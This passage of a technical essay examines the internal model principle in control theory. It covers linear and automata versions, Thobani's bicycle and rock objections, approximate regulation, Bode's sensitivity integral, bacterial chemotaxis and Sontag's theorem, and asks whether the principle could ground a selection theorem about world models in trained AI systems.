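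Each controller that failed relied on an exact match between numbers that nothing kept matched. One needed the heater's strength to be exactly 1, another needed a cart with no spring, and the last needed two heaters whose strengths stayed in proportion. A small change breaks such a match. The integrator on each room's own error doesn't need one, because the loop can't settle until that error is zero.

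Integral control does rely on an exact value inside the controller. If the integrator leaks slightly, so that $\dot z = x - 0.1z$, the first room settles at about $0.09d$ when $a = b = k = 1$. This error is nearly as large as the one from measuring the disturbance but being wrong about the heater. The theorem avoids this problem by holding the internal model fixed. Bin and colleagues stress in their 2022 review that the perturbations apply to the plant and not to the controller. This assumption is reasonable for an engineer who can build a very accurate integrator, but harder to justify for a network whose weights all come from training.

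The theorem assumes robustness to more perturbations than necessary. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013) prove that a controller for tracking a reference signal must contain the full internal model if it is robust to arbitrarily small changes in just one of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. This holds even if the changes are restricted to rank-one matrices. But if the changes have a more special structure, a smaller model can be enough. In one of their examples, a controller makes a vibrating system with uncertain damping follow a constant target. The damping doesn't affect the system's response to a constant input, so the controller doesn't have to account for it.

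Rejecting disturbances can also require less of a controller than tracking targets does. Laakkonen's *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) uses a stricter definition, in which a robust controller must regulate every plant that it stabilizes. Laakkonen shows that reference signals alone make the internal model necessary, but notes that requiring one may be too strong when there are only disturbances. In the two rooms, for example, the single integrator still works if only the rates of heat loss can change, because heat loss has no effect on a room whose $x$ is already zero.

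So a regulator must contain only as much of a model as the possible changes require. Variety in the plant determines how much that is, as variety in the tasks did in Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem. For a selection theorem about AI, the changes that a system must survive therefore matter at least as much as how well it performs.

### What stays fixed is what the controller models

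The exosystem's matrix $S$ is fixed in the theorem. Suppose the oscillating controller has a frequency of 1, with $a = b = k = 1$, and the disturbance's frequency rises to 1.1. The controller's frequency stays at 1, and the error no longer goes to zero but settles into an oscillation with about 23% of the disturbance's amplitude. Control theorists call the problem of handling a changed exosystem *adaptive* regulation and treat it separately, as Bin, Astolfi and Marconi explain.

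The controller therefore models the part of its surroundings that stays the same and needs no model of the part that varies. The same integral controller works in every room with positive $a$ and $b$, so someone who took it apart could tell that it was built to cancel constant disturbances but would learn nothing about the room or the heater. The theorem doesn't require a model of the plant, though a controller can contain one. The controller for the cart on a spring does, because its designer built it around an estimate of the cart's position and speed.

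This is a problem for using the principle as a template for AI, because a world model has to cover the effects of an agent's actions. In the linear theorem, $A$ and $B$ describe those effects, and they belong to the plant, not the exosystem. In a heated room, the theorem would therefore guarantee a model of something like the weather, but not of how the heater affects the temperature.

The perturbed plant also has to remain linear. A slight nonlinearity can turn a disturbance at one frequency into a signal that also contains two and three times that frequency, and an oscillator tuned to the original frequency can't produce those harmonics. Constant disturbances avoid this problem because a constant passed through a fixed nonlinear function is still a constant. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi note that integral control still removes the error after small nonlinear changes to the plant, provided the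 disturbances are small and constant and the controlled plant was stable enough before the changes.

### How much stronger it is than the good regulator theorem

Researchers often mention the internal model principle together with the good regulator theorem, though the two results differ on almost every point. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe the principle as in some sense formalizing the good regulator slogan, and Nayebi similarly presents it as making the slogan precise for linear control.

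| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle for linear systems |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The outcome has the lowest possible entropy | The error goes to exactly zero |
| Time | One response to one state | Continuous regulation |
| Input to the regulator | The system's state, by assumption | The error, as a conclusion |
| Changes the same regulator must survive | None | Every small change in the plant's parameters |
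| Meaning of "model" | The action is a function of the state | Part of the controller has the exosystem's dynamics |
| What the model is of | The system's state | The exosystem only |
| Regulators covered | At least one of the best | Every one that meets the conditions |
| A constant action | Can count as a model | Fails |

The last two rows matter most for a selection theorem. Conant and Ashby's result leaves open whether any particular regulator is a model, whereas Francis and Wonham's conclusion applies to every controller that meets their conditions, including one that nobody designed. Their conclusion also excludes trivial models. A heater with a constant output can cancel only one value of $d$. *General agents contain world models* (2025) objects to the good regulator theorem on the ground that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model. That objection doesn't apply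 to the internal model principle, which requires particular dynamics inside the controller.

The principle establishes copying, and with it tracking, among the four meanings of "contains a model". It also establishes a limited kind of use. The assumption of a stable loop rules out an oscillator that isn't connected to the heater, like the clock on the wall, because it would keep running when there was no outside signal. So changing the state of the internal model changes what the heater does. The model generates the output that cancels the disturbance, but the controller doesn't use the model to compare possible actions.

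The copy needn't be a separate component, either. Take a controller with two stores, each of which leaks into the other:

$$\dot z_1 = z_2 - z_1 + x, \qquad \dot z_2 = z_1 - z_2$$

The sum of the two stores is an integrator, since $\dot z_1 + \dot z_2 = x$, although neither store is one on its own. This controller satisfies the theorem just as one with a single integrator does. A large network could spread the copy over thousands of units in the same way, and a researcher who examined the units one at a time could miss it.

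Nayebi objects that earlier results of this kind rely on strong axioms, cover only specialized and exactly optimal regulation, or do not show what an agent must represent. The good regulator theorem has the last of these problems. The linear internal model principle avoids it, but its setting is specialized. It assumes that the equations are linear, that the error is exactly zero, and that the world is already divided into an exosystem, a plant and a controller. Wonham has since proved a version for plain sets and functions, which removes the need for linear equations.

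## Wonham's general version and the objection that it is trivial

Wonham (1976) proved the general version for abstract automata, which are systems that step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. Wonham's restatement of 2018 separates two claims:

- **Assertion 1.** A controller that has error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model of the exosystem.
- **Assertion 2.** A controller that regulates perfectly, and still does so when the system's parameters change, must have error feedback and an internal model.

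Error feedback means that the outside world affects the controller only through the error. This is an assumption in Assertion 1 and a conclusion in Assertion 2, where it follows from what the controller achieves. Only Assertion 2 has the form of a selection theorem, but the objection that the principle is trivial is mostly about Assertion 1.

### The first assertion on a ring of squares

Let $x$ be the state of the whole system, meaning the exosystem, plant and controller together, and let $\alpha$ be the rule that takes it to the next state. The controller's part of $x$ is $\gamma(x)$. The good states are those with zero error. Wonham makes four assumptions:

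- *Internal stability.* Each exosystem state has one matching state of the whole system. A system in a matched state moves to another matched state, and from any starting state it eventually reaches one.
- *Perfect regulation.* Every matched state is good.
- *Error feedback.* In a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
- *Detectability.* Someone who watched only the controller could eventually work out which matched state the system started in.

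For example, all four assumptions hold for a pursuit on a ring of $N$ squares. The target moves one square clockwise at every step. The pursuer moves one square clockwise if it shares the target's square, and otherwise stays where it is. The target is the exosystem, the pursuer is the controller, and the good states are those in which they share a square. If they start apart, the target reaches the pursuer within $N-1$ steps, and from then on they move together.

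The proof first derives the rule by which the controller moves on its own. In a good state, the controller's present state determines its next one, so there is a function $G$ with $G(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$. For the pursuer, $G$ is "move one square clockwise".

The matched states are all good, so $G$ applies to them too. Let $F$ be the exosystem's rule and $\varphi(w)$ the controller state that goes with exosystem state $w$. Then

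$$\varphi(F(w)) = G(\varphi(w)),$$

which is the equation for copying. It remains to show that different exosystem states go with different controller states. If two of them shared a controller state, $G$ would take the controller through the same sequence forever in both cases. Nobody watching the controller could then tell them apart, which contradicts detectability.

The pursuer's model does have some content. If the target moved anticlockwise around a ring of eight squares, the pursuer would meet it once every seven steps and immediately lose it. So the pursuer's rule encodes the target's direction, while the pursuer finds the target's position by waiting.

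Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* treats detectability as a rule for labelling states, not a demand on the controller. Under this rule, two states count as different only if the controller eventually behaves differently in them. Wonham similarly notes that one can drop the condition by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", the part that the controller's behaviour reveals. This makes the theorem more general but weakens its conclusion. For example, a doorstop perfectly models its observable factor, because that factor has only one state.

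### How perturbation makes the controller run on its own

In Assertion 2, the controller's next state could in principle depend on everything. Write it as $g(w, p, c)$, where $w$, $p$ and $c$ are the states of the exosystem, plant and controller. Suppose that $w$ goes with $p$ and $c$ when regulation is perfect, and that the controller's next state is $c'$. Now change the parameters of all three parts, so that the matching states become $R(w)$, $S(p)$ and $T(c)$. Regulation is still perfect, and Wonham's equation becomes

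$$g\big(R(w),\, S(p),\, T(c)\big) = T(c').$$

The right-hand side contains neither $R$ nor $S$. Wonham then assumes *rich parameter perturbation*, meaning that $R(w)$ and $S(p)$ pass through every possible state as the parameters of the exosystem and plant vary. The controller's next state is the same throughout, so it can depend only on $T(c)$. The controller therefore runs on its own when regulation is perfect, and the argument for Assertion 1 applies.

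As in the linear theorem, the exosystem's dynamics do not change. A perturbation only moves the exosystem to a neighbouring path with the same dynamics. Wonham compares these dynamics to the shape of the river in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, where a pilot learns to steer by the shape in his head and not by the one he sees.

Rich perturbation is a much stronger assumption than the small changes in the linear theorem. The equation also requires that changes to the plant not affect the controller's matching state, since $T$ depends only on the controller's parameters. The integrator in the heated room doesn't meet this requirement, because its total settles at $d/b$, which depends on the heater's strength. It satisfies the conditions of Assertion 1, but the derivation of Assertion 2, at least as written, doesn't cover a change in the heater. Wonham presents the scheme only as a possible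 basis for versions in more structured settings.

### The bicycle and the rock

Thobani, whose paper appeared in *Synthese* in 2024, argues that Wonham's definition of an internal model includes systems that plainly don't have one.

The first example is a bicycle on bumpy ground. The exosystem is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in that height at each step. The controller is the suspension spring, and the plant is the frame. Regulation counts as perfect when the ground is level. Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the previous one until the change falls below 0.1, after which the ground stays level. Higher ground compresses the spring more, so each height corresponds to a different spring length. On level ground the length stays the same, so its next value depends only on its present one. The spring therefore counts as a model of the ground.

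Thobani objects that the spring makes no predictions and can't run offline, because the ground sets its length at every moment. The integrator also stays constant at zero error, but it would keep the heater at the same output if someone replaced the thermometer's signal with a constant zero. The spring would instead extend if someone lifted the bicycle off the ground. Wonham's condition can't distinguish the two, because it requires only that the controller's next state be a function of its present state, whether or not something outside is holding the controller in place.

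One could add a requirement that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller during perfect regulation. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle rarely check for anything like this, and that a second example would satisfy the requirement anyway.

In that example, high and low waves alternate on a beach. A rock contains a natural clock, perhaps in the pattern of its radioactive emissions, that is never in the same state twice. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, while a low one drags it to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's location then records whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock records how much time has passed, which together determine whether the present wave is high or low.

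We can sort the rock's states into two groups, those that occur with a high wave and those that occur with a low one. The groups alternate in step with the waves, so the rock has an internal model of the waves. The same method works for any deterministic exosystem, given a clock and a mark that records how the exosystem started.

But whoever sorts the states must already know how the waves behave. With alternating waves the rule is short, since a rock on the beach after an even number of waves means that the present wave is high. With a complicated exosystem, the sorter would have to start from the recorded state and apply the exosystem's rule once for every step on the clock, and so would be doing all the modelling. Thobani makes the related point that the clock has infinitely many states, so a stored list of the states in each group would be infinitely long. Nobody could use the rock to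 predict the waves unless the states in a group had some other measurable feature in common.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must produce predictions that an agent or controller can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to *use*, one of the four meanings of "contains a model". Thobani doesn't require the model to be completely cut off from the world, a requirement that would exclude any controller that still responds to errors.

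### Does robustness exclude the rock?

Assertion 2 does not exclude the rock, even though robustness excluded the controllers in the linear examples that worked only by coincidence. The rock has no task at which it could fail. If every state counts as good, no change to the waves or the beach can spoil regulation, so the rock is perfectly robust. Perturbation is supposed to show that the controller runs on its own, which the rock already does.

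Thobani paraphrases internal stability as the requirement that the exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and plant. Wonham also requires the system to reach a matched state from every starting state, and this condition does exclude the rock. If a swimmer carried the rock from the beach to the seabed, the states that used to go with high waves would go with low ones, and nothing would correct this. By contrast, a pursuer moved to the wrong square would return to a matched state within $N-1$ moves.

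More generally, if every state is good, error feedback implies that nothing outside the controller ever affects it. If the exosystem keeps cycling through different states, a controller that is out of step with it then stays out of step, and the system never reaches a matched state. Wonham's full conditions can therefore hold for such an exosystem only if some states are bad and the controller responds to them.

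This reply to Thobani has limits. An analyst could declare that a misplaced rock isn't a possible state, and the theorem would apply to the example again. More importantly, Thobani's main target is the definition, and the rock meets the definition whether or not the theorem applies to it. We learn little from the words "internal model" unless we also know that the system met the theorem's conditions. A researcher who found a one-to-one correspondence between a trained network's states and its environment would not know from that alone that the network was a better model than the rock.

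### How much is left to prove

A reader of Harwood's explanation reduced the proof of Assertion 1 to three correspondences. Each state of the system corresponds to one future, because the system is deterministic. That future corresponds to the controller's future states, because of detectability. The controller's future states correspond to its present state, because of error feedback. The system's state therefore corresponds to the controller's state, and the reader asked whether the theorem simply assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied that this "sounds about right", and that Wonham also claims the assumptions hold naturally when a real controller is doing its job.

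If we assume the one-to-one correspondence $\varphi$ from the start, almost nothing is left to prove. We can *define* $G$ by $G(\varphi(w)) = \varphi(F(w))$, and the copying equation holds automatically. Assertion 1 is then close to a definition of "internal model". By this standard, someone who relabelled the squares of the ring A, B, C and so on would have made a model of the target.

That seems a fair description of the mathematics. The theorem's value depends on whether its assumptions are true of real systems, and an engineer can check them for a thermostat or an autopilot by inspecting the wiring. A trained network usually receives much more than an error signal, and nobody designs it to run on its own when the error is zero. So Assertion 2 is the important part for AI. It tries to derive error feedback from performance by assuming perturbations that reach every state of the world outside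 the controller.

### The controller as a Bayesian reasoner

Baltieri and colleagues ask whether a control theorist's internal model has any formal connection to the models in Bayesian accounts of the mind. They define a model as a map from one system onto another that respects how both change over time. The second system can be simpler. For example, if a target moves around a ring of eight squares, a device that records only whether the target's square is odd or even, switching at every step, is a model of the target.

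Baltieri and colleagues then use the map in reverse, going from each state of the model to the set of possible states that go with it. As in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, this set is a belief. When the device reads "even", its belief is that the target is on square 0, 2, 4 or 6, and after one step its belief is that the target is on 1, 3, 5 or 7. They prove that beliefs obtained this way always change consistently with *Bayesian filtering*, the standard method for tracking a hidden state that changes.

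This is a very limited kind of filtering. A Bayesian filter normally predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction using an observation, but here observations never change the belief, because the controller runs on its own. The beliefs for different controller states also never overlap, whereas a forecaster's beliefs on two different days could both allow for rain.

This shows that the two fields' models are formally related, with the control theorist's as a special case. It doesn't answer Thobani's objection, because the rock's groups of states also give it beliefs about the waves, and these update just as consistently. An observer attributes these beliefs too, and Baltieri and colleagues note that the same system can have many Bayesian interpretations. None of these interpretations has to play any part in how the system works.

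Their analysis also weakens the claim that the controller models its environment specifically. Three of their assumptions imply only that, once regulation is perfect, the controller models the *full* system, including itself. This is easy to satisfy, since any part that runs on its own is a model of a whole that contains it. To show that the controller models the environment alone, they need a fourth assumption, that in the long run each environment state goes with exactly one state of the full system. They consider this strong and hard to motivate. An ordinary thermostat violates it, because the heater keeps switching on and off while the weather stays the same.

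### No actions, no bad states and no noise

Harwood asks whether the principle works as a selection theorem, whether its assumptions carry over to general agents, and whether its models resemble an agent's world model. Harwood's short answer to all three is somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

One reason is that the controller doesn't have to act on the world. A radio-controlled clock runs on its own when it is right and corrects itself from a time signal when it is wrong. It satisfies all four of Wonham's assumptions, with the time of day as the exosystem. Unlike the rock, it would be useful for making predictions, but it has no effect on the world. The rule $\alpha$ combines all the ways in which the parts of the system affect one another, so the theorem can't distinguish a controller that steers the world from one that only tracks it. The linear theorem is more demanding because its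 controller has to cancel a disturbance.

The theorem also describes the controller's model only in good states. A pursuer that has lost the target waits, with no estimate of where the target is. The theorem guarantees nothing about an agent's model when things have gone wrong and the agent has to return to a good state, which is probably when it needs a world model most.

The model also does not have to respond to changes in the world. Harwood's explanation follows the 1976 paper, in which the system only has to remain in good states once it reaches them. Two unconnected clocks that show the same time satisfy that version, even though moving the hands of one has no effect on the other. The 2018 version requires the controller to resynchronize, but only after an error has appeared.

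Finally, everything is deterministic. If the target randomly stays put on one step in ten, the pursuer has only about a 12% chance of staying with it for 20 steps. A pursuer that kept watching could always stay within one square of the target by waiting whenever it got ahead, but it would have to take in information even while succeeding, which violates error feedback. Baltieri and colleagues make the same point about any controller that has to stay within a margin of error despite noise. It must keep reacting to the noise, so it never meets the proof's starting condition of running on its own.

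## Regulation within a tolerance

In every version so far, the internal model principle assumes that the error goes to exactly zero. No trained network meets that standard, so it matters whether a regulator still needs a model when its error only has to be small. In the heated room it doesn't. Let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, let $d$ be constant, and let the heater push back in proportion to the present error:

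$$\dot x = -x + u + d, \qquad u = -kx$$

The room settles at $x = d/(1+k)$. With $k = 99$, the remaining error is 1% of $d$. The controller has no integrator or other memory, so it cannot contain a copy of the exosystem.

This controller is also robust. If the heater is 10% weaker than the designer thought, the error rises only to 1.1% of $d$, and the designer could allow for this by choosing $k = 110$. The controller doesn't need an exosystem either. If the disturbance never exceeds some size $D$, the error eventually stays within $D/(1+k)$, whether the disturbance is constant, oscillates at an unknown frequency or varies at random. So the assumption of zero error can't be relaxed even slightly, because for every tolerance above zero, some $k$ meets it without a model.

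The controller's output still tracks the disturbance. When the room has settled, $u = x - d$, so any controller that holds the error to 1% of $d$ must have an output within 1% of $-d$. Someone could work out the disturbance quite accurately from the heater's output. But if the thermometer's signal were stuck at zero, this heater would return to its usual level at once, unlike one controlled by an integrator.

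Bin, Astolfi and Marconi distinguish three standards of regulation:

- *Asymptotic* regulation means that the error goes to zero.
- *Approximate* regulation means that the error eventually stays within some bound $\varepsilon$.
- *Practical* regulation means that the designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired by adjusting the controller.

The heater with a large $k$ achieves practical regulation, and high gain can do the same for some nonlinear plants. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2019) describes an earlier design that has no component that can generate the ideal control signal. Instead, the design estimates the effect of the disturbance from recent measurements and cancels it. The designer can bring its performance as close to ideal as they like by making the estimator's gain high enough.

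High gain can also compensate for a wrong model. The oscillating controller from the linear case, tuned to a frequency of 1, left an error of 23% when the disturbance's frequency was 1.1. Raising its gain $k$ from 1 to 20 cuts the error to just under 1%, although the model's frequency is still 1. A small error is therefore weak evidence that a regulator's model is accurate.

It is safer to infer good regulation from a good model than the reverse. Bin, Bernard and Marconi propose a regulator that fits its internal model to data while it runs, and they prove a bound on its error that depends on how well the best available model predicts. If one of the candidate models is exactly right, the error can go to zero. This shows that a good model is enough for good regulation, but a selection theorem has to show that good regulation requires a good model.

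### What high gain costs

Most real controllers can't use unlimited gain. Bin, Bernard and Marconi list the usual drawbacks of high gain, including large temporary swings (peaking) and amplified noise. With $k = 99$, a 0.1 °C fluctuation in the thermometer's reading changes the heater's output by enough to warm the room by 9.9 °C if that output change lasted.

Delay is an even bigger problem. Suppose the unit of time is an hour, so that the room takes a few hours to settle after a disturbance if the heater doesn't respond. With $k = 99$, a one-minute delay between a change in temperature and the heater's response is enough to make the temperature swing more and more widely.

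A slightly leaky integrator avoids this:

$$\dot z = x - 0.01z, \qquad u = -z$$

The leaky integrator also holds the error to about 1% of a constant disturbance, but remains stable with a delay of an hour. The two controllers differ in their *gain*, the size of the controller's output relative to its input, at different frequencies. Any linear controller that holds the error to 1% in this room needs a gain of at least 99 at frequency zero. The proportional controller has that gain at every frequency, while the leaky integrator's gain is 100 at frequency zero and only about 1 at a frequency of 1.

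Concentrating the gain has a price of its own. For a disturbance at frequency $\omega$, let $S(\omega)$ be the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Below 1, feedback helps, and above 1, it makes the error worse. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, review a result of Hendrik Bode's, which in its simplest form is

$$\int_0^\infty \ln S(\omega)\, d\omega = 0.$$

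Reducing the error at some frequencies increases it at others if the plant and controller are each stable on their own and their combined response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies. Two lags in a row are enough to ensure that fall-off. Engineers call this trade-off the *waterbed effect*. With the leaky integrator, for example, a disturbance at a frequency of 1 causes an error 40% larger than it would with no control.

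The trade-off does not apply to the proportional controller in the simplified room, which has only one lag. The integral there equals $-\pi k/2$, and feedback helps at every frequency. But a real thermometer or heater adds another lag, and the trade-off then applies. If the plant is unstable without control, the integral is positive, so the total amplification must exceed the total improvement.

A controller could in principle spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it did no harm, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover point out that this requires an impractically large bandwidth. Suppose that feedback has no effect above some frequency, and that the controller must cut errors to 1% over part of the range below it. The integral then sets a minimum for the worst amplification in the rest of that range.

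| Share of the range with errors cut to 1% | Worst amplification elsewhere is at least |
|---|---|
| One half | 100 times |
| One tenth | 1.67 times |
| One hundredth | 1.05 times |

A controller with limited bandwidth can therefore achieve a large improvement only in a narrow range of frequencies, which has to be where the disturbance is. If the disturbance oscillates, the controller needs a strong response near the disturbance's frequency and a weak one elsewhere. The simplest device with such a response is a lightly damped oscillator tuned to that frequency. If its input stopped, the oscillator would keep swinging in a near copy of the disturbance while slowly dying away.

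### Is an approximate model necessary?

Bode's integral constrains the error at each frequency, not what is inside the controller, so it doesn't prove that a limited controller needs an approximate model. For the simplest controllers, one can prove that need directly. Suppose the controller has a single store that leaks at rate $\lambda$, and that its gain must be at least 99 at frequency zero and at most 1 at a frequency of 1. Then $\lambda$ can't be much more than 0.01, so the store must be nearly an integrator, holding its contents for about 100 hours.

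The argument fails with more stores. Two in a row, each with a leak of 0.1, satisfy both limits on the gain but make the loop unstable in the heated room. A general theorem would probably have to combine the tolerance, the limit on gain and the stability of the loop to bound how far the controller's dynamics could be from the exosystem's. Some theorems about agents have roughly this form, with regret in place of the tolerance.

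Control theorists' proofs that an internal model is necessary still usually assume zero error. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) extends the principle to much less regular disturbances, but it still defines an internal model by what the regulator can generate while the error is identically zero. Bode's trade-off also depends on the kind of controller. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) analyses a controller with built-in time delays that falls outside the usual assumptions of Bode's integral. This controller can widen the bands it suppresses around a disturbance's harmonics without the usual penalty. The approximate version of the principle is therefore a plausible conjecture with good engineering reasons behind it, but a safety argument should not rely on it.

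### Nonlinear plants may rule out exact regulation

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi prove that for some nonlinear problems, no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can be both exact and robust. Requiring exact regulation is therefore not a general way to keep the theorem.

Their counterexample is hardly more complicated than the heated room:

$$\dot x = w_1 + q(w) + u$$

The disturbance $w_1$ is a sinusoid of frequency 1, and $q$ is zero in the designer's equations. A perturbation replaces $q$ with a small continuous function of the exosystem's state. The exosystem doesn't change, but its effect on the plant can now include a constant and harmonics at frequencies 2, 3, 4 and so on. However small the permitted perturbations are, they can produce every sufficiently small combination of a constant and the first $N$ harmonics, for any $N$. Specifying such a combination takes $2N+1$ numbers.

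When the error is zero, the controller has to cancel this signal while running on its own, so its starting state has to determine which signal it produces. Suppose the controller has ten state variables. The exosystem adds two, making twelve, but a constant and six harmonics have thirteen coefficients. A smooth function of twelve numbers can't cover a thirteen-dimensional region, so some small perturbation requires a signal that the controller can't produce. Adding state variables only moves the problem to a higher harmonic. The same counting showed why two rooms need two integrators, but here the required number has no limit.

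For a large class of nonlinear plants, a designer can achieve exact regulation if the equations are exactly right, and approximate regulation if they are slightly wrong. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude that approximate regulation is the proper aim when a nonlinear system is uncertain. This can make the internal model principle vacuous as a basis for a selection theorem. If no controller of some kind is both exact and robust, then the claim that every exact and robust controller of that kind contains a model is true only because none exist. Recurrent neural networks with smooth units are one such kind.

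The result depends on allowing every small continuous perturbation. If the plant's equations remain polynomials of a fixed degree and only their coefficients change, exact robust regulation is still possible in some cases. The result might also not apply to discontinuous controllers or those with infinitely many state variables, though Bin, Astolfi and Marconi note that building one may require approximations that make regulation inexact.

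They also identify a goal between exact and approximate regulation. A controller with oscillators at chosen frequencies can remove exactly those frequencies from the error, even after small nonlinear perturbations, provided that the loop stays stable and settles into a regular oscillation. The remaining error contains only other frequencies. They prove only that the oscillators are sufficient. Still, requiring that specific frequencies be absent from the error might be a better starting point for a necessity theorem than requiring only that the whole error be small.

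The same idea works for linear plants that would need an infinitely large model. Humaloja, Kurula and Paunonen (2017), in *Approximate Robust Output Regulation of Boundary Control Systems*, consider waves on a ring-shaped membrane whose outer edge must move in a prescribed way. The velocity at each point on the edge is a regulated variable, and the principle requires a copy of the exosystem for each of these infinitely many variables. Exact robust control therefore needs an infinite-dimensional controller.

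Humaloja and colleagues instead describe the motion of the edge as a sum of simple patterns, and give the controller a copy of the exosystem for only some of them. Their simulation uses a constant pattern and five pairs of sines and cosines, so the controller has 11 copies. The error in those patterns goes to zero, and the total error falls below the chosen tolerance because little of the required motion lies in the remaining patterns. If the plant then changes slightly, the error in the modelled patterns still goes to zero, but the rest of the error may exceed the original tolerance. This is a natural example of an approximate internal model, though they designed it in and don't show that every controller within the tolerance needs one.

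### A regulator that evolved

Bacteria have controllers that nobody designed. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When it senses more of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, it tumbles less, so it keeps going the same way. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate returns towards its previous level. Biologists call this *adaptation*. In control terms, the cell regulates the activity of its receptors against a constant disturbance.

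The mechanism uses methyl groups, small chemical tags that make receptors more active. An enzyme called CheR adds them and another called CheB removes them. In a simplified model, CheR works at a constant rate $r$, and CheB works only on active receptors, at a rate proportional to their activity $A$:

$$\dot m = r - cA$$

The methylation level $m$ can settle only when $A = r/c$, whatever the attractant concentration. So $m$ integrates the error in $A$.

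Uri Alon and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, varied the levels of the cell's chemotaxis proteins over a wide range. The steady tumbling rate and the time taken to adapt varied considerably, but the precision of adaptation did not. This is possible because, in the equation, changing $r$ or $c$ moves the level to which activity returns without stopping it from returning. *Exponential Signaling Gain at the Receptor Level Enhances Signal-to-Noise Ratio* similarly reports that higher levels of CheB reduced the receptors' activity but did not change the kinetics of adaptation. These experiments altered the controller, which Francis and Wonham's theorem holds fixed.

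In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that a leading model of bacterial chemotaxis contains integral feedback. They also argued that robust, perfect adaptation requires some form of it.

Later measurements showed that adaptation isn't perfect. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that it becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises. Precision also depends on the attractant, and *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* gives serine as a well-known exception to precise adaptation. The same paper puts the time to adapt to a large dose of aspartate (1 millimole per litre) at around ten minutes. Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues (2010), in *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*,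 measured signalling after sudden steps in concentration and found the time courses hard to reconcile with existing models of precise adaptation.

Some imprecision is unavoidable, because a receptor has only a few methylation sites and an integrator can't keep adding once it is full. The molecular model in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) still adapts precisely over several orders of magnitude of concentration and accounts for the different responses to aspartate and serine.

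Strictly, then, the argument from perfect adaptation to integral feedback doesn't apply to the real bacterium, which only adapts within a tolerance. Biochemists have still found the feedback, which works through methylation, so natural selection produced something close to an internal model even in an imperfect regulator. This is one case, and constant signals require only the simplest internal model, but it fits the conjecture about limited controllers.

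High gain would also be unsuitable for a bacterium, which needs to react to a change and then return to its previous state. If we use the heated room as a model of the bacterium, a proportional controller with $k = 99$ would never let $x$ exceed 1% of a sudden lasting change in $d$, so the cell would barely react to new food. With an integrator and $k = 1$, $x$ first rises to about 55% of $d$ and then returns to zero.

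### Signal detection instead of robustness

Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* replaces the assumption of robustness with *signal detection*, the requirement that the output reflect sudden changes in the input. Robustness is hard to test in biology, because it means that a cell would still adapt after every small change to its wiring, including new direct connections between the attractant and the motors. The theorem also doesn't require dividing the system into plant and controller.

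Let $d$ be the external signal and $y$ the output that should return to zero. Signal detection means that some time derivative of $y$ depends directly on the present value of $d$, in every state of the system. In the simplest case it is the first derivative:

$$\dot y = \beta(y, z) + \alpha(y, z)\,d, \qquad \alpha \neq 0$$

Here $z$ is the rest of the system's state. Sontag also assumes that $y$ goes to zero from every starting state, that the exosystem keeps returning close to where it started, and that two technical conditions hold, which all linear systems satisfy. These conditions make it possible to choose $z$ so that the outside signal affects it only through $y$.

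If $y$ stays at zero, so does $\dot y$, and therefore

$$d = -\frac{\beta(0, z)}{\alpha(0, z)}.$$

The external signal is now a function of $z$, which evolves without input because $y$ is zero. So $z$ can generate every signal to which the system adapts. For the room with an integrator, the formula gives $d = kz$. In the chemotaxis model that Sontag analyses, the integrator is the total concentration of bound and unbound receptors, which changes at a rate equal to the error in activity.

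Signal detection excludes some of the same coincidences as robustness. The controller that measured $d$ and applied $u = -d$ fails the requirement, because with $b = 1$ the disturbance never affects $x$ at all. But a small change to that controller lets it back in. Suppose its sensor lags behind the disturbance:

$$\dot m = d - m, \qquad \dot x = -x - m + d$$

The temperature now reacts to a change in $d$ and then returns to zero, so the theorem applies. But this controller is no more robust than the original, since it never receives the temperature either. The internal model is $z = m - x$, the sensor's reading minus the room's error. Subtracting the two equations gives $\dot z = x$, so $z$ is an integrator, but it combines the states of the controller and the room and can't be found by taking the controller apart. Sontag's theorem is more general because it drops the division into plant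 and controller, but as a result it doesn't identify where the model is, which a researcher looking inside a network would want to know.

The theorem also requires $y$ to reach exactly zero. If the error only has to become small, signal detection implies a weaker conclusion. In the heated room, a controller that responds only to the present temperature can't let $x$ rise to half of $d$ and then bring it down to 1%, because under such a controller $x$ moves towards its resting value without reversing direction. The controller must therefore have some memory, but not necessarily of the disturbance. A timer that switched $k$ from 0 to 99 after ten hours would produce the same rise and fall, at least for the first disturbance.

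## What could stand in for structural stability in a trained system

An AI version of the internal model principle can't reuse Francis and Wonham's assumptions unchanged, because a trained network has no plant matrices to perturb and never brings its error to exactly zero. The table lists five things such a version must specify and shows how the linear theorem specifies them, with the integrator in the heated room as an example.

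| | Linear theorem | Room with an integrator |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The plant's parameters and the way outside signals enter it, by any small amount | The rate of heat loss $a$ and the heater's strength $b$ |
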